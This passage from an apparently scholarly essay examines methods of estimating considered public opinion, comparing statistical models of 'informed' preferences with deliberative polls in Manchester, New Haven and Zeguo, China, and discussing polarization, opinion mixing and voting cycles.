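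Ahlstrom-Vij also treats the larger changes in these groups as evidence that the quizzes measure political knowledge properly. That evidence seems weak. People with low scores are further from full marks, so their calculated opinions will tend to change more with almost any quiz whose scores are related to opinion.

His own example is Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. He used a 2017 survey of 2,194 people that included six questions testing political knowledge. In that sample, 49.4 percent had voted to remain, and the model raised this to 54.5 percent. Remain lost the referendum with 48.1 percent, so a change of that size would have reversed the result. He also proposes that elections might count modelled votes instead of the votes people cast, though he presents this as an idea for further study.

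### Knowing about politics and knowing the relevant facts

A person can answer six questions about politics correctly without knowing much about the European Union. In 2001, Martin Gilens separated general political knowledge from knowledge of facts about particular policies. He found that policy-specific facts substantially influenced opinion, and that measures of general knowledge did not adequately capture this influence. In a survey experiment, he gave some randomly chosen respondents a true fact before asking for their views. People who learned that crime had been falling were less keen to spend more on prisons, and people who learned how little of the federal budget goes to foreign aid were less keen to cut that aid.

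Random assignment is a considerable strength here, because the people who received the fact are unlikely to have differed beforehand from those who didn't. Gilens found that the facts had the most effect on respondents with high general knowledge, whose opinions Bartels and Althaus use as the standard for everybody else. If one figure would change these respondents' minds about foreign aid, then a calculation that gives everyone their opinions falls short of informed opinion about aid. But a single fact is a very one-sided briefing, and Gilens could presumably have found true facts that pushed opinion the other way.

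General knowledge scores may also measure more than knowledge. *Extending the Enlightened Preference Approach*, a blog post about the method under another name, compares the quiz to a "Political IQ" test. Somebody who can name several foreign leaders has probably followed the news for years and may absorb it faster than average. Setting everyone's score to the maximum could therefore mean asking what people would think if they were cleverer and had been interested in politics since their youth. Althaus regards this breadth as an advantage over deliberative polls, arguing that being informed includes habits of thought and background knowledge that take more than a couple of days to acquire. Thus his method, although no respondent actually goes through the improvement, is a more ambitious idealization than Fishkin's and somewhat closer to Yudkowsky's people who "thought faster".

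### Whether informed people can stand in for the others

In the worked example, the 20 percent of group A who are informed determine the calculated opinion of the whole group. In a survey of 1,000 people, about 120 informed respondents would represent all 600 members of group A. Because the calculation relies on fewer answers, its result of 52 percent would have a margin of error of about 5.8 points either way, compared with 3.1 points for the raw 57.6 percent, even if every assumption behind the calculation were correct.

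The more serious difficulty is that informed people may differ from the rest of their group in some way that the survey didn't record. Suppose that in group A, 20 percent of the self-employed and 70 percent of everyone else support the policy, whatever they know. Suppose also that the self-employed make up 60 percent of the informed members of the group and 20 percent of the rest. Support is then 40 percent among the informed (0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 70) and 60 percent among the rest (0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 70), as in the table, although knowledge has no effect on anyone in the group. Informing everyone in group A would therefore leave its support at 56 percent. If the effect in group B is real, informed support in the whole public would be 61.6 percent, which is four points above current support, whereas the calculation showed a fall of 5.6 points.

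If the survey had asked about self-employment, an analyst could correct for it, which is a reason to include many characteristics. Althaus's models include education, income, age, race, gender, occupation, religion, party, union membership, home ownership and several others. Luskin and colleagues object that any list is limited, and that the method still compares different people, whereas a deliberative poll can raise the knowledge of particular people and show whether their opinions change.

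An analyst can also control for too many characteristics. Holding constant something that knowledge would have changed removes part of the effect of knowledge from the estimate. Ahlstrom-Vij leaves out authoritarian attitudes for this reason, even though they predict political opinions well, because learning about politics early in life may affect whether a person develops an authoritarian disposition. He includes party and religious affiliation, partly so that the informed version of a person keeps her central commitments and remains recognizably her.

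There is a sensible reason to hold party constant, but doing so is a decision about which parts of a person to idealize, and researchers cannot settle it from the data. Some people support a party because they are mistaken about what it stands for. Holding party constant preserves the effects of that mistake, while letting it vary might turn a lifelong socialist into a conservative because of a quiz score.

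### Whether deliberation does more than inform

Even a perfect calculation of how knowledge affects opinions would match the result of a deliberative poll only if learning were the only thing that changed participants' minds. Luskin and colleagues distinguish gains in information from gains in thought and involvement, and they concentrate on information partly because it is the easiest to measure. At a weekend on crime, someone might learn no new facts and still change her mind because she asked herself for the first time how many guilty people she would let go to protect an innocent one, or because she liked the people in her group.

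A three-day poll of citizens from across the EU, held before the June 2009 European Parliament elections, gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. Compared with a control group, participants became more liberal about immigration, greener on climate change and more favourable to the EU. In *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment*, Sanders tested five explanations for these shifts, including increased knowledge, the quality of discussion and pressure to conform within small groups, and found none of them satisfactory. The measured gains in knowledge may therefore account for less of the change than Fishkin's argument suggests.

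Deliberation could also affect how people's opinions fit together. Political scientists call this constraint, roughly how well one can predict a person's view on one issue from her views on others. *A different take on the deliberative poll* argues that research on deliberative polls has focused on changes in the answers to individual questions and paid little attention to constraint. This criticism also applies to the statistical method as Althaus uses it, because he models each question separately. An analyst can learn from it, for example, that 52 percent would want lower taxes and 55 percent better hospitals, but not how many would want both or how they would pay for them.

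### The two methods on the same people

Sturgis (2003), in *Knowledge and collective preferences*, estimated informed opinion by regression, as Bartels and Althaus did, and compared the estimates with the results of a deliberative poll of the same respondents. Using the same respondents matters because a sampling difference between two groups could look like a disagreement between methods. The data probably came from the British poll on political issues that Sturgis (2002) had analysed in his doctoral thesis, *Political attitudes*. SCPR, the research institute that interviewed the Manchester sample, also carried out that poll.

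The questions covered a range of prominent policy areas. Under both methods, political awareness strongly affected individuals' preferences. Most of these effects cancelled out in the totals, but collective opinion still shifted substantially on a significant minority of issues. Sturgis describes the two sets of estimates as broadly similar and concludes that this lends "some" support to the validity of both methods.

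His caution is right, but the agreement is still some evidence for both methods because they are vulnerable to different errors. Unmeasured differences between informed and uninformed people can bias the regression, but they cannot by themselves make participants in a deliberative poll change their answers over a weekend. A biased panel of experts can distort a deliberative poll, but not a calculation based on answers people gave beforehand. If either error were large, the estimates would probably diverge, unless both errors happened to push them in the same direction.

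The agreement between the two methods is less impressive when both find little change on most questions, because they will then look similar even if neither predicts change well. The informative cases are the minority of questions on which opinion moved a lot. The methods could also agree on the totals while disagreeing about which people would change their minds, which might matter to someone whose own view is at stake. Because the methods share a sample, both estimates may be unusual in the same way if the people who attend deliberative polls are unusual.

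On familiar issues, with a good survey to work from, a government could reasonably calculate informed opinion instead of paying to bring people together at a hotel, since the totals are broadly similar. But this would not have worked for the Texas electricity companies, because the calculation can only use the opinions of people who already understand the subject to estimate what the whole public would think. In 1996 hardly any customers knew what wind power cost, and a quiz about Congress would have picked out politically informed Texans who had never thought about it.

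## New Haven 2002: what causes opinions to change

In Manchester and Texas, researchers could measure only the effect of the whole process, from the invitation to the final questionnaire. In March 2002, the organizers of a poll in the New Haven area of Connecticut added an experiment that separated the effect of the sessions from that of the rest of the process.

### Two issues in random order

Participants considered whether the regional airport should expand, maintain or end its passenger service, and whether towns should share the property-tax revenue from new businesses. Interviewers spoke to 1,032 people, of whom 133, about one in eight, attended. Attendees were better educated than the people who stayed away and more likely to live in New Haven itself.

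As Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues explain in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, the organizers randomly assigned participants to sixteen small groups. They then randomly chose eight groups to discuss the airport on Saturday morning and tax sharing in the afternoon, while the other eight discussed them in the opposite order. On Sunday all the groups discussed both issues again. Participants answered the same questions in the first telephone interview, after the Saturday morning session and at the end of the weekend.

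Before the Saturday questionnaire, both halves of the sample had received the same booklet and eaten dinner with their groups, and both had had the same weeks to talk at home. The only systematic difference between them was what they had spent the morning on. If the booklet, the news or gratitude to the hosts had changed people's minds about tax sharing, opinions should have changed about equally in both halves.

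| | Began with the airport (64 people) | Began with tax sharing (68 people) |
|---|---|---|
| **Tax sharing:** first interview | −0.07 | −0.15 |
| After Saturday morning | −0.09 | 0.16 |
| End of weekend | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| **Airport:** first interview | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| After Saturday morning | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| End of weekend | 0.34 | 0.53 |

Scores run from −1 to 1. A positive tax score means preferring voluntary or state-encouraged sharing to leaving each town in control of its own revenue. A positive airport score means preferring to expand the service rather than end it.

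The half of participants who spent the morning on tax sharing moved 0.31 towards it, while the other half moved 0.01 away from it. The difference of about 0.33 estimates the effect of the session, with a 95 percent interval from roughly 0.17 to 0.48. A correlation of 0.05 within small groups would widen that interval to about 0.15 to 0.50. The other half turned to tax sharing in the afternoon and moved by 0.32. People in New Haven and people in the surrounding towns moved about equally, although a city and its suburbs may have different stakes in sharing revenue.

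The airport results are less clear. By the end of the morning, enthusiasm for expansion had fallen by 0.17 among people who had just discussed it and by about 0.08 among people who had not. The interval for the difference runs from −0.11 to 0.27, so the morning results are compatible with no effect or a moderate one. Discussion seems to have done little, because the half that discussed the airport in the afternoon moved slightly back towards expansion. Farrar and colleagues suspect that most of the change on this issue happened before the weekend, as people read the booklet and talked to friends, family and coworkers.

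They attribute the contrast to people having already heard the arguments about the airport. The area's main newspaper ran 74 articles on airport expansion in the year before the poll and mentioned revenue sharing seven times. After that much coverage, people may be close to the views they would hold with full information, or they may be too entrenched to change their minds in a weekend. Either would result in little change, so a poll that finds little change cannot show which is true. A note in the published version, *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (2010), reports a correlation of −0.61 across seven deliberative polls between participants' initial knowledge and the average net change, meaning that opinions tended to change less when participants knew more at the start. Seven polls is a small sample, but the direction agrees with the Danish euro poll, in which a well-informed public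 barely changed its views.

### Whether people need to talk

The New Haven experiment isolates the effect of the whole session, not of conversation alone, because each session combined small-group discussion with questions to a panel of experts. Participants also learned a lot during the session. In the half that began with tax sharing, correct answers about that subject rose from 24 to 64 percent over the period that ended on Saturday morning, compared with a rise from 27 to 34 percent in the other half. Both halves had the booklet, so presumably many people had not read the part on tax sharing very closely.

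Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer separated information from discussion differently. In *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (2003), they followed a citizens' jury of a dozen people who spent four days considering the future of a rough track through the rainforest in Queensland, Australia. The jurors' attitudes changed more during the information phase, when they inspected the track and heard witnesses, than during the formal discussion that followed. Goodin had earlier called the private weighing of arguments and imagining of other people's positions "deliberation within", and the jury's results suggest that much of deliberation takes this private form.

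However, all the jurors received information before they discussed the issue. If either the information or the discussion could have changed their minds, most of the change would be credited to whichever came first. A recent experiment shows how this can happen. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,173 Americans to prepare for a short online discussion in one of three ways. Some spent seven minutes answering questions from a chatbot instructed to stay neutral and ask about their reasoning. Others answered similar questions in writing on their own, and the rest watched an irrelevant video. Everyone then discussed a policy, such as work requirements for Medicaid, in groups of three.

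| Average movement on a seven-point scale | Chatbot | Writing alone | Irrelevant video |
|---|---|---|---|
| During preparation | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| From first answer to last | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

People who had reflected with the chatbot changed their opinions more before the discussion than people who had watched the video, but less during it (0.55 against 0.70). Total movement was about the same in all three conditions. Reflection and conversation seem to have been partial substitutes, at least in half-hour sessions with text chat and no experts. The video group also provides a rough measure of how much people's answers vary when they have learned nothing relevant, which the Manchester researchers lacked. Their answers moved by a quarter of a point within minutes.

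A known weakness of thinking alone is that people mostly think of reasons for what they already believe. Li and colleagues found some sign of this. People who wrote by themselves ended the preparation with slightly more extreme views than people who watched the video.

The New Haven and Queensland results are therefore easier to reconcile than they first appear. In both places, people changed their minds when they heard from witnesses or experts in person at an organized event. New Haven shows that mailing people a booklet can be a poor substitute when the subject is obscure. But neither study included people who heard the experts without talking to one another, so neither can show whether discussion is necessary. If it is unnecessary, a government could get considered opinion much more cheaply by paying people to watch a balanced set of lectures, and a calculation that adjusts only for knowledge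 would leave out less than its critics fear.

### Whether groups drift towards extremes

Discussion might also do harm. Cass Sunstein argues that members of a discussion group tend to end up with a more extreme version of the view they first leaned towards, which he calls the law of group polarization. He gives two main reasons. In a group that leans one way, most of the arguments members think of will favour that side, so they hear new reasons for what they already believed. People also want the others to think well of them, and adjust their positions once they see what the group favours.

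In 2005 Sunstein tested this in Colorado with David Schkade and Reid Hastie. They put about sixty people from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs into small groups, keeping the two cities separate. The groups discussed a climate treaty, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, and tried to reach a joint decision on each. The researchers published the results in 2007 as *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, a reference to the national holiday that Ackerman and Fishkin had proposed. In confidential answers after the discussion, people from Boulder were more liberal on all three issues than before, and people from Colorado Springs were more conservative. Differences of opinion within the groups had also shrunk.

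Such effects in a deliberative poll would make considered opinion partly an accident of seating. Luskin, Sood and colleagues looked for them in *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), which pools 21 deliberative polls with about 6,000 participants. Their unit is one small group's opinion on one issue, which gives them 2,601 cases. With opinions on a scale from 0 to 1, they define:

convergence = standard deviation before − standard deviation after

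polarization = (average after − average before) × *s*

Here *s* is 1 if the group's average started above 0.5 and −1 if it started below. Groups that move from 0.60 to 0.65 or from 0.40 to 0.35 both score 0.05, because each has moved towards the nearer extreme. The formula for domination is the same except that *s* is 1 if the group's more advantaged members started above the group's average and −1 if they started below. If the men in the group that moved from 0.60 to 0.65 had started at an average of 0.55, the group would have moved away from their opinion and would score −0.05 for domination by men.

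| | Average | Share of cases above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | 0.013 | 59.5% |
| Polarization | −0.022 | 45.4% |
| Domination by men | 0.008 | 46.4% |
| Domination by the better educated | −0.013 | 44.7% |
| Domination by people with higher incomes | 0.000 | 48.5% |

These effects are tiny. In a group of twenty, two people who each move a tenth of the scale towards the average can produce more convergence than this. On average, groups became slightly more moderate, not more extreme. Participants did change their opinions, by about a fifth of the scale on average, but not in the patterns that Sunstein and other critics had predicted.

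Even the slight convergence may have little to do with discussion. In two later polls, the variance of opinion typically fell by 6 or 7 percent among people who answered the questionnaire twice without deliberating. A fall of that size would lower a standard deviation of 0.25 by almost 0.01, most of the 0.013 drop in the table.

Luskin and colleagues, who include Fishkin, have an obvious interest in the result, but their evidence against a general tendency to polarize is strong. It does not refute the Colorado experiment, whose groups were like-minded and were trying to agree. A deliberative poll assigns people to groups at random, discourages shows of hands and requires no joint decision. Luskin and colleagues think these features explain the difference, though they had no polls without them for comparison. A citizens' assembly that must agree on recommendations lacks some of this protection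 and might well behave more like the Colorado groups.

They also draw a stronger conclusion, that the near-zero averages suggest participants were weighing the merits of the arguments. I am wary of this because a biased briefing could produce the same averages. Suppose the briefing pushes every group to the left by 0.1. Groups that started on the left would count as polarizing and groups that started on the right as moderating, so with equal numbers of each, the average would be zero. The measures can therefore easily miss distortion that affects all the groups alike, although they can detect distortion that arises inside small groups.

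### Opinion mixing

Averages and variances also don't show whether people have changed places in the order from least to most supportive. If everybody moves halfway towards the average, the most enthusiastic person is still the most enthusiastic. If some sceptics become supporters while some supporters develop doubts, the variance might stay the same even though different people are at each end. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) call this reordering "opinion mixing" in *Beyond Polarization* and regard it as better evidence of reconsideration than a uniform drift to the middle.

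They measure it with Kendall's τ. For every possible pair of participants, they check whether the one who was more favourable before is still more favourable afterwards. τ is the share of pairs that kept their order minus the share that reversed it. It equals 1 if nobody has changed places and is around 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Shifting everyone's opinion by the same amount does not change τ.

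The researchers applied this to two large online polls that Stanford ran with Meta. In the 2022 poll, 6,342 people deliberated and a control group of 6,101 only answered the surveys. On 69 of 71 questions, mixing was greater among the people who deliberated, as it was on 41 of 44 questions in the smaller 2023 poll. In 2022, variance rose on 28 questions among the people who deliberated and on two in the control group, so deliberation sometimes left people further apart.

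The result is very consistent, but the effect is modest. The median τ in 2022 was 0.248 with deliberation and 0.296 without it. Since the share of pairs that keep their order is (1 + τ)/2, about 62 percent of pairs kept their order with deliberation and 65 percent without it. Most of the reshuffling happened even when people answered twice without deliberating, and much of that is probably the inconsistency that Converse found.

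Mixing doesn't rule out conformity either. Dana might start at 4 out of 10 in a room that mostly supports a proposal, and Eli at 6 in a room that mostly opposes it. If each drifts towards the majority in their room, Dana may end at 7 and Eli at 3. Their order would then have reversed without either considering an argument. Goyal and colleagues calculate τ across the whole sample, so conformity within many separate rooms would register as mixing.

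In a third poll, held in 2021 with students from 38 American colleges and universities, researchers had a language model rate 6,232 statements from 116 groups for how far each supported the proposal, how well the speaker justified it and whether it was new to the discussion. Groups whose statements were one point more supportive, on a scale from 0 to 2, moved about 1.6 points further in favour on a ten-point scale. Among people who said nothing on the topic, the difference was 1.2 points. Both associations were stronger in groups that gave more justification, but novelty made no detectable difference.

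Silent listeners' opinions moved with the conversation. If the conversation caused this, people can change their minds without speaking. But the poll had no control group, and a persuasive booklet could have influenced both what the talkers said and what the listeners later answered. The role of justification suggests that people were responding to reasons rather than conforming, but the model scored whether a statement included "examples or anecdotes", and a vivid anecdote can persuade without being a good reason.

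### A vote that goes round in circles

Deliberation may also make it easier to turn individual opinions into a collective choice. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that majority voting can go in a circle even if every voter's preferences are perfectly consistent. Here are three voters with three of the options from New Haven:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
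| **Ann** | Local control | Voluntary sharing | Mandatory sharing |
| **Ben** | Voluntary sharing | Mandatory sharing | Local control |
| **Carol** | Mandatory sharing | Local control | Voluntary sharing |

Ann and Carol prefer local control to voluntary sharing, Ann and Ben prefer voluntary to mandatory sharing, and Ben and Carol prefer mandatory sharing to local control. Each option loses to another by two votes to one, so whoever sets the order of votes can decide which option wins.

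The options can be arranged on a line by how much sharing they involve, with local control at one end, voluntary sharing in the middle and mandatory sharing at the other end. Ann and Ben each like an option less the further it lies from their favourite in either direction. Rankings that all fit one line in this way are called single-peaked. Carol's ranking doesn't fit, because her first choice is at one end and her second is at the other. After discussion, she might still want mandatory sharing most but decide that voluntary sharing is better than none. Voluntary sharing would then beat local control with the votes of Ben and Carol, and beat mandatory sharing with those of Ann and Ben. The cycle would be gone, although all three would still have different favourites.

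In 1948 Duncan Black showed that when everyone's ranking fits one line and the number of voters is odd, the median voter's favourite cannot lose. Against any option to its left, it wins the votes of the median voter and everyone whose favourite lies further right, who together form a majority. The same reasoning applies in reverse to options on its right.

In a 2013 paper, Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean tested whether deliberation brings people closer to this condition. They measure this by the largest share of people whose rankings fit a common line, which is two-thirds in the first example and 1 in the second. *Disaggregating Deliberation’s Effects* cites figures from an earlier version of the paper, in which the share rose by an average of 0.10 across thirteen issues. It rose by 0.13 on the ten that had received little or moderate public attention, which implies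 almost no change on the other three. Their results also suggest that people may agree less about the best option even as they agree more about how the options are related.

The New Haven experiment indicates that the sessions raised the share of people whose rankings fit a single line. Among people who began with tax sharing, the share on that issue rose from 0.47 to 0.78 by the end of the morning. In the other half, it rose only from 0.56 to 0.63 over the morning, then to 0.84 after that half's own session on tax sharing. On the airport, the share for the whole sample rose only from 0.77 to 0.81. Farrar and colleagues mention the high starting figure as a sign that people had already thought about the airport, but note that the number of options also affects it. With three options, the share can't fall below two-thirds, because at least one option is ranked last by no more than a third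 of people and can serve as the middle of the line. With the four options on tax sharing, the minimum is one-third. Measured from these minimums, the airport started 31 percent of the way to a perfect fit and tax sharing 28 percent, so the two issues started almost level.

New Haven also had no cycle to remove. On both issues, one option could already beat every other before deliberation, though on tax sharing the winner changed from state incentives to voluntary agreements. Sharing a line doesn't always mean that people are reasoning better, either. Carol may have thought that voluntary sharing would let rich towns opt out while still costing money to run, which is a good reason to rank it last. If the briefing booklet presents the options as degrees of one thing, participants may adopt that framing and overlook an objection like hers.

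### Telling reasons from conformity

Someone who reconsidered an issue and someone who went along with the group can give identical answers in the second survey. To tell them apart, researchers would have to vary the arguments people hear separately from the makeup of their groups. If people respond to reasons, those who hear the same arguments should change their opinions similarly whatever the rest of their group thinks, and different arguments should have different effects. If they conform, the change should depend on who else is in the group. In Manchester, a group's starting position had a small effect of this kind on its members. Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019), in *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, propose a statistical method for measuring persuasion within small groups and apply it to a large randomized experiment.

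Even that would be incomplete, because people influence one another partly by offering arguments. A participant who changes their mind after sitting next to a nurse may be deferring to her or may have learned something about hospitals. It would help to ask participants to explain the best argument on each side, and to check whether they abandon the new opinion when they learn that a fact behind it was wrong. Learning this should make them reconsider if they had been following reasons, but not necessarily if they had been following the group.

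Participants may also have changed their answers to please the organizers. Both halves of the New Haven sample had the same hosts and received the same 200 dollars, so a general wish to be agreeable cannot explain why only one half changed its mind about tax sharing that morning. But participants could have picked up from the session which answer the organizers seemed to want. A better test would be to have an apparently unconnected polling firm ask the same questions months later, or to have participants make a choice that costs them something, such as signing up for a more expensive electricity tariff. Organizers could also give some groups a differently written booklet or a different panel. Farrar and colleagues point out that only some participants would then receive the best available version of the process, leaving fewer people from whom to estimate considered opinion. Changing the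 order of the issues avoids this problem, since everyone eventually discusses both.

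## Zeguo: a deliberative poll under one-party rule

In 2005 the Communist Party leaders of Zeguo, a manufacturing township in Zhejiang province in eastern China, promised in advance to fund the construction projects that a random sample of residents rated highest. The Texas electricity companies, by contrast, were free to ignore what their customers told them. *Public Consultation through Deliberation in China*, an account from the organizers' side, calls the Zeguo poll the first the organizers know of that a government ran itself and whose results it then carried out as policy.

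Zeguo belongs to Wenling, a county-level city whose officials had held public question-and-answer meetings since 1999. According to *Participatory budgeting and political representation in China* (Frenkiel 2020), Zeguo's party secretary, Jiang Zhaohua, attended an international conference on deliberative democracy in 2004. The political scientist Baogang He then helped him bring in Fishkin's method.

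### Thirty projects and money for twelve

Officials had about 40 million yuan to spend and a list of 30 projects that would cost 137 million. Fishkin, He and colleagues (2010), in *Deliberative Democracy in an Unlikely Place*, report that the organizers drew 275 names from the household registration list. Of these, 269 people completed the first questionnaire and 257 came to the event on 9 April 2005, for which they were paid 50 yuan, then about six dollars. That is 93 percent of the sample, against about 26 percent in Manchester. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the turnout partly to a legacy of authoritarian rule, under which people expect to take part in public exercises. Such high attendance removes most of the self-selection that affects other deliberative polls, though some residents may have felt obliged to accept the township's invitation.

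The sample did not represent everyone who lived in Zeguo. Households chose which member would answer, and about two-thirds of the participants were men. The registration list covers permanent residents, but about as many migrants, roughly 120,000, also lived in the township. The sample was also probably not quite the simple random sample that Fishkin and colleagues describe. According to Study Times, the newspaper of the Central Party School, the organizers used numbered ping-pong balls to draw four people from each village of 1,000 or more and two from each smaller one. A resident of a village of 4,000 would then have been a quarter as likely to be drawn as a resident of a village of 1,000.

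Participants spent one day in sixteen small groups and in sessions with experts. Local high school teachers moderated. Participants rated each project from 0 (extremely unimportant) to 10 (extremely important) before and after the day's discussions. The ranks below are based on the average ratings.

| Project | Before | After | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary sewage works for the whole town | 8.92 | 9.71 | 1 | 1 |
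| Wenchang Main Avenue | 8.25 | 9.24 | 3 | 2= |
| Danyan waste station | 7.53 | 9.14 | 6 | 4 |
| Muyu waste station | 7.29 | 8.86 | 8 | 5 |
| Citizen Park | 6.96 | 7.44 | 12 | 6 |
| Environmental works for three industrial zones | 6.67 | 6.89 | 15 | 11 |
| "Exemplary street" | 6.75 | 6.49 | 14 | 12 |
| Shuangchen Road, first stage | 6.97 | 6.12 | 11 | 14 |
| Donghe Road reconstruction | 7.14 | 5.83 | 10 | 17 |
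| Wenchang Park, second stage | 5.18 | 3.50 | 28 | 30 |

The English article describes the Danyan and Muyu projects as sewage treatment, but the Chinese project list in *协商民主的基层实践程序与效能检验* (Han and Siu 2017), a study of how Wenling's forums work, describes them as refuse-transfer stations.

Twelve of the 30 averages changed significantly at the 10 percent level, the fairly lenient threshold the researchers used. By 2010 the township had built all twelve top-rated projects and none of the others. Jiang had not expected residents to care so much about the environment and so little about roads and projects meant to improve the town's image.

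Yet he could have learned most of this from the first questionnaire. Ten of the top twelve projects after deliberation had also been in the top twelve before it. The other two, the industrial-zone works and the "exemplary street", replaced two roads. Deliberation did make the priorities clearer, because five projects finished at 8.9 or above and the sixth at 7.4. But asking a random sample seems to have mattered more for choosing what to build than letting it deliberate.

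The averages are also based only on people who rated a project both times. Although 235 participants completed both questionnaires, that number ranged from 81 to 167 depending on the project. Some participants may have skipped projects they had no opinion on, such as a road in another village.

### Public spirit and four questions about the township

Fishkin and colleagues interpret the changes in support as a growth in public spirit. They rated each of the 30 projects from 1 to 5 for how widely its benefits would spread across the township, and this rating correlated at 0.655 with the change in support. Support rose for sewage works that would serve everyone and fell for roads that would serve particular villages.

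Better-informed selfishness could produce the same pattern. A participant who learns that a proposed road won't reach her village has a reason to rate it lower, and in a sample drawn from 89 villages, most people will be in her position. To tell the two explanations apart, the researchers would need to know whether people also withdrew support from projects in their own villages.

Participants learned something, though the questions used to test this were odd. They covered how fast the township's revenue had grown, how many migrants lived there, how many parks it had, and which of four goods was not a major local product. On average, correct answers rose from 31 to 42 percent. On two of the questions, participants had initially done about as well as they would have by guessing.

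The researchers repeated the Manchester test of whether people with higher final knowledge scores accounted for more of the net change. They clearly did on village roads, the township's image and cultural heritage, all of which lost support. On sewage and waste, which gained the most attention, knowledge had no significant effect. These results give weaker support than the article suggests for its conclusion that learning drove the changes "in large measure", and knowing the number of parks is a poor measure of whether somebody understands sewage.

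Richer participants showed little sign of dominating. On eight of ten project categories, the sample moved away from the initial position of entrepreneurs and merchants. Opinions within small groups converged in 71 percent of cases, which is more often than usual, and on sewage and waste they converged in every group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to growing agreement on projects that benefit everybody. Part of the convergence on sewage and waste must be arithmetic, since the average rating reached 9.2 and left little room for people to differ.

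### What the officials gained and kept

Jiang was open about his motives. He said he had given up some final decision-making power, but "we gain more power back", because the process made the choices more legitimate and easier to carry out. He meant perceived legitimacy, and he had reason to want it. When a nearby town gave land to chemical plants without consulting anyone, it faced riots, and villagers blocked its roads. Fewsmith, in *Taizhou Area Explores Ways to Improve Local Governance*, discusses Zeguo in the context of the many reports of rural unrest at the time.

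Income from land also made the experiment easier. *No Money, No Representation* (Ye 2018) argues that it made local governments more willing to open their budgets. As Frenkiel explains, a rich township sends most of the tax it raises to the county government but can spend its land revenue without interference from above. Spending it in public protects officials from accusations of corruption. Wenling's authorities later included participatory budgeting in evaluations of local officials, so that it affected their pay and promotion.

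The leaders controlled which projects residents considered. According to a Hoover Institution report, the government drew up the 30 projects after listening to proposals from the local People's Congress (the township's legislature) and an advisory body. Officials also set the total and organized the experts who wrote the feasibility studies and drafted the briefing materials. Fishkin and his colleagues helped add arguments for and against each project. The People's Congress held the final vote and approved the results overwhelmingly. Residents therefore had no legal right to the outcome and depended on a political promise from Jiang.

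Participants could rank a park against a road, but could not rank either against a clinic or lower fees. The questionnaire did not ask how the township should raise money from land, or what officials should spend on themselves. Han and Siu report that many Zeguo officials feared the public would seize on spending on entertainment, housing and cars if people could question the budget. Their fear was realistic, since residents and deputies who discussed the whole budget in neighbouring Xinhe in 2005 got the government to cut its spending on new vehicles from 700,000 to 500,000 yuan and put the difference into running water.

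### From a deliberative poll to a budget meeting

Zeguo's leaders widened the agenda. Participants in a second poll in March 2006 again chose construction projects, after which Jiang appointed an official for environmental affairs and found about a million yuan more for the environment. In 2008 the poll covered the entire township budget. The organizers drew 197 people from voter registers, so households no longer decided who took part. Seventy-five of the 97 deputies to the People's Congress watched the discussions and adjusted the budget at their own meeting a week later. This was new, since the congresses in the Wenling towns had previously been able to do little more than rubber-stamp the government's proposals (Chen 2008).

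Frenkiel says the meetings followed the strict rules of deliberative polling only until 2009. Han and Siu analyse only the 2005 data, because they consider that year's procedure the strictest and describe the later ones as "localized". In 2010, for example, according to their timetable, participants were still chosen by lot and still filled in questionnaires. They also had to visit at least five households beforehand to collect opinions. But the head of the township government explained the rules and chaired a plenary session, a role that Fishkin's design gives to a neutral person.

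The full method lasted about four years, while a looser budget meeting that kept some selection by lot continued for much longer. Frenkiel, whose fieldwork in Wenling ran to 2020, calls the Zeguo process "weakly institutionalized". In June 2025 the official press was still celebrating Wenling's budget meetings. Shen, Dai and Zhao, in *第一视点丨听民声 解民忧 聚民智*, report that the 2025 round covered 77 city departments and local governments. One man they interviewed had been chosen by lot to discuss the culture and tourism bureau's budget with 31 other members of the public. He asked for another 100,000 yuan to promote two local geological parks, and the bureau's budget changed accordingly. Journalists who credit Xi Jinping, Zhejiang's party secretary in 2005, with encouraging the meetings chose this success story, so it is weak evidence of how officials treat unwelcome requests.

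Open budget meetings spread further than random samples did. Within Wenling they grew from two townships to six in 2008, and then to city departments. Outside Zeguo, organizers in the city mostly relied on volunteers, invitations or quotas, and Han and Siu list only Zeguo's model as using a random draw. *参与式预算技术环节的有效性分析* (Han, 2017) describes a Shanghai sub-district that used a deliberative poll to allocate community funds and a Yunnan county that let residents take part in budgeting. Chengdu's participatory budgeting programme, built on village councils, is among the largest in the world, according to *A large-scale field experiment on participatory decision-making in China* (Wu, Mai and colleagues, 2025). But most Chinese experiments have been short-lived, and *Local Government*, an overview of participatory budgeting in China, names Wenling's as the longest-lasting.

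### Authoritarian deliberation

*Authoritarian deliberation* (He and Warren, 2011) gave its name to the combination of deliberation and authoritarian rule. The paper distinguishes democracy from deliberation, though the two are usually found together. Democracy gives those affected by a decision some power over it, through votes and rights. Deliberation is communication that influences people by persuading them, without threats or payment. A ruler can therefore invite deliberation, and even follow its conclusions, while keeping the power to decide.

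*Authoritarian Deliberation in China* (He and Warren 2017) explains why a ruler might want to consult the public. Rulers who govern by command get poor information, because subordinates have reasons to hide what they know. Suppressing dissent becomes difficult when hundreds of millions of people are capable of protest. Consultation also spreads the blame for painful decisions, since citizens who took part are partly responsible. These reasons closely fit Jiang's account, unsurprisingly, since Baogang He advised him.

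He and Warren see two possible paths. On one, officials keep deliberation local and limited to approved subjects, and it stabilizes one-party rule by meeting people's demands a little at a time. On the other, deliberation gradually leads to democracy. Officials need the cooperation of everyone a decision affects, so they have to include more people. People who have been consulted come to expect it, which makes it hard to stop consulting them. And when discussion ends in disagreement, officials cannot plausibly claim a consensus, so they have to let people vote.

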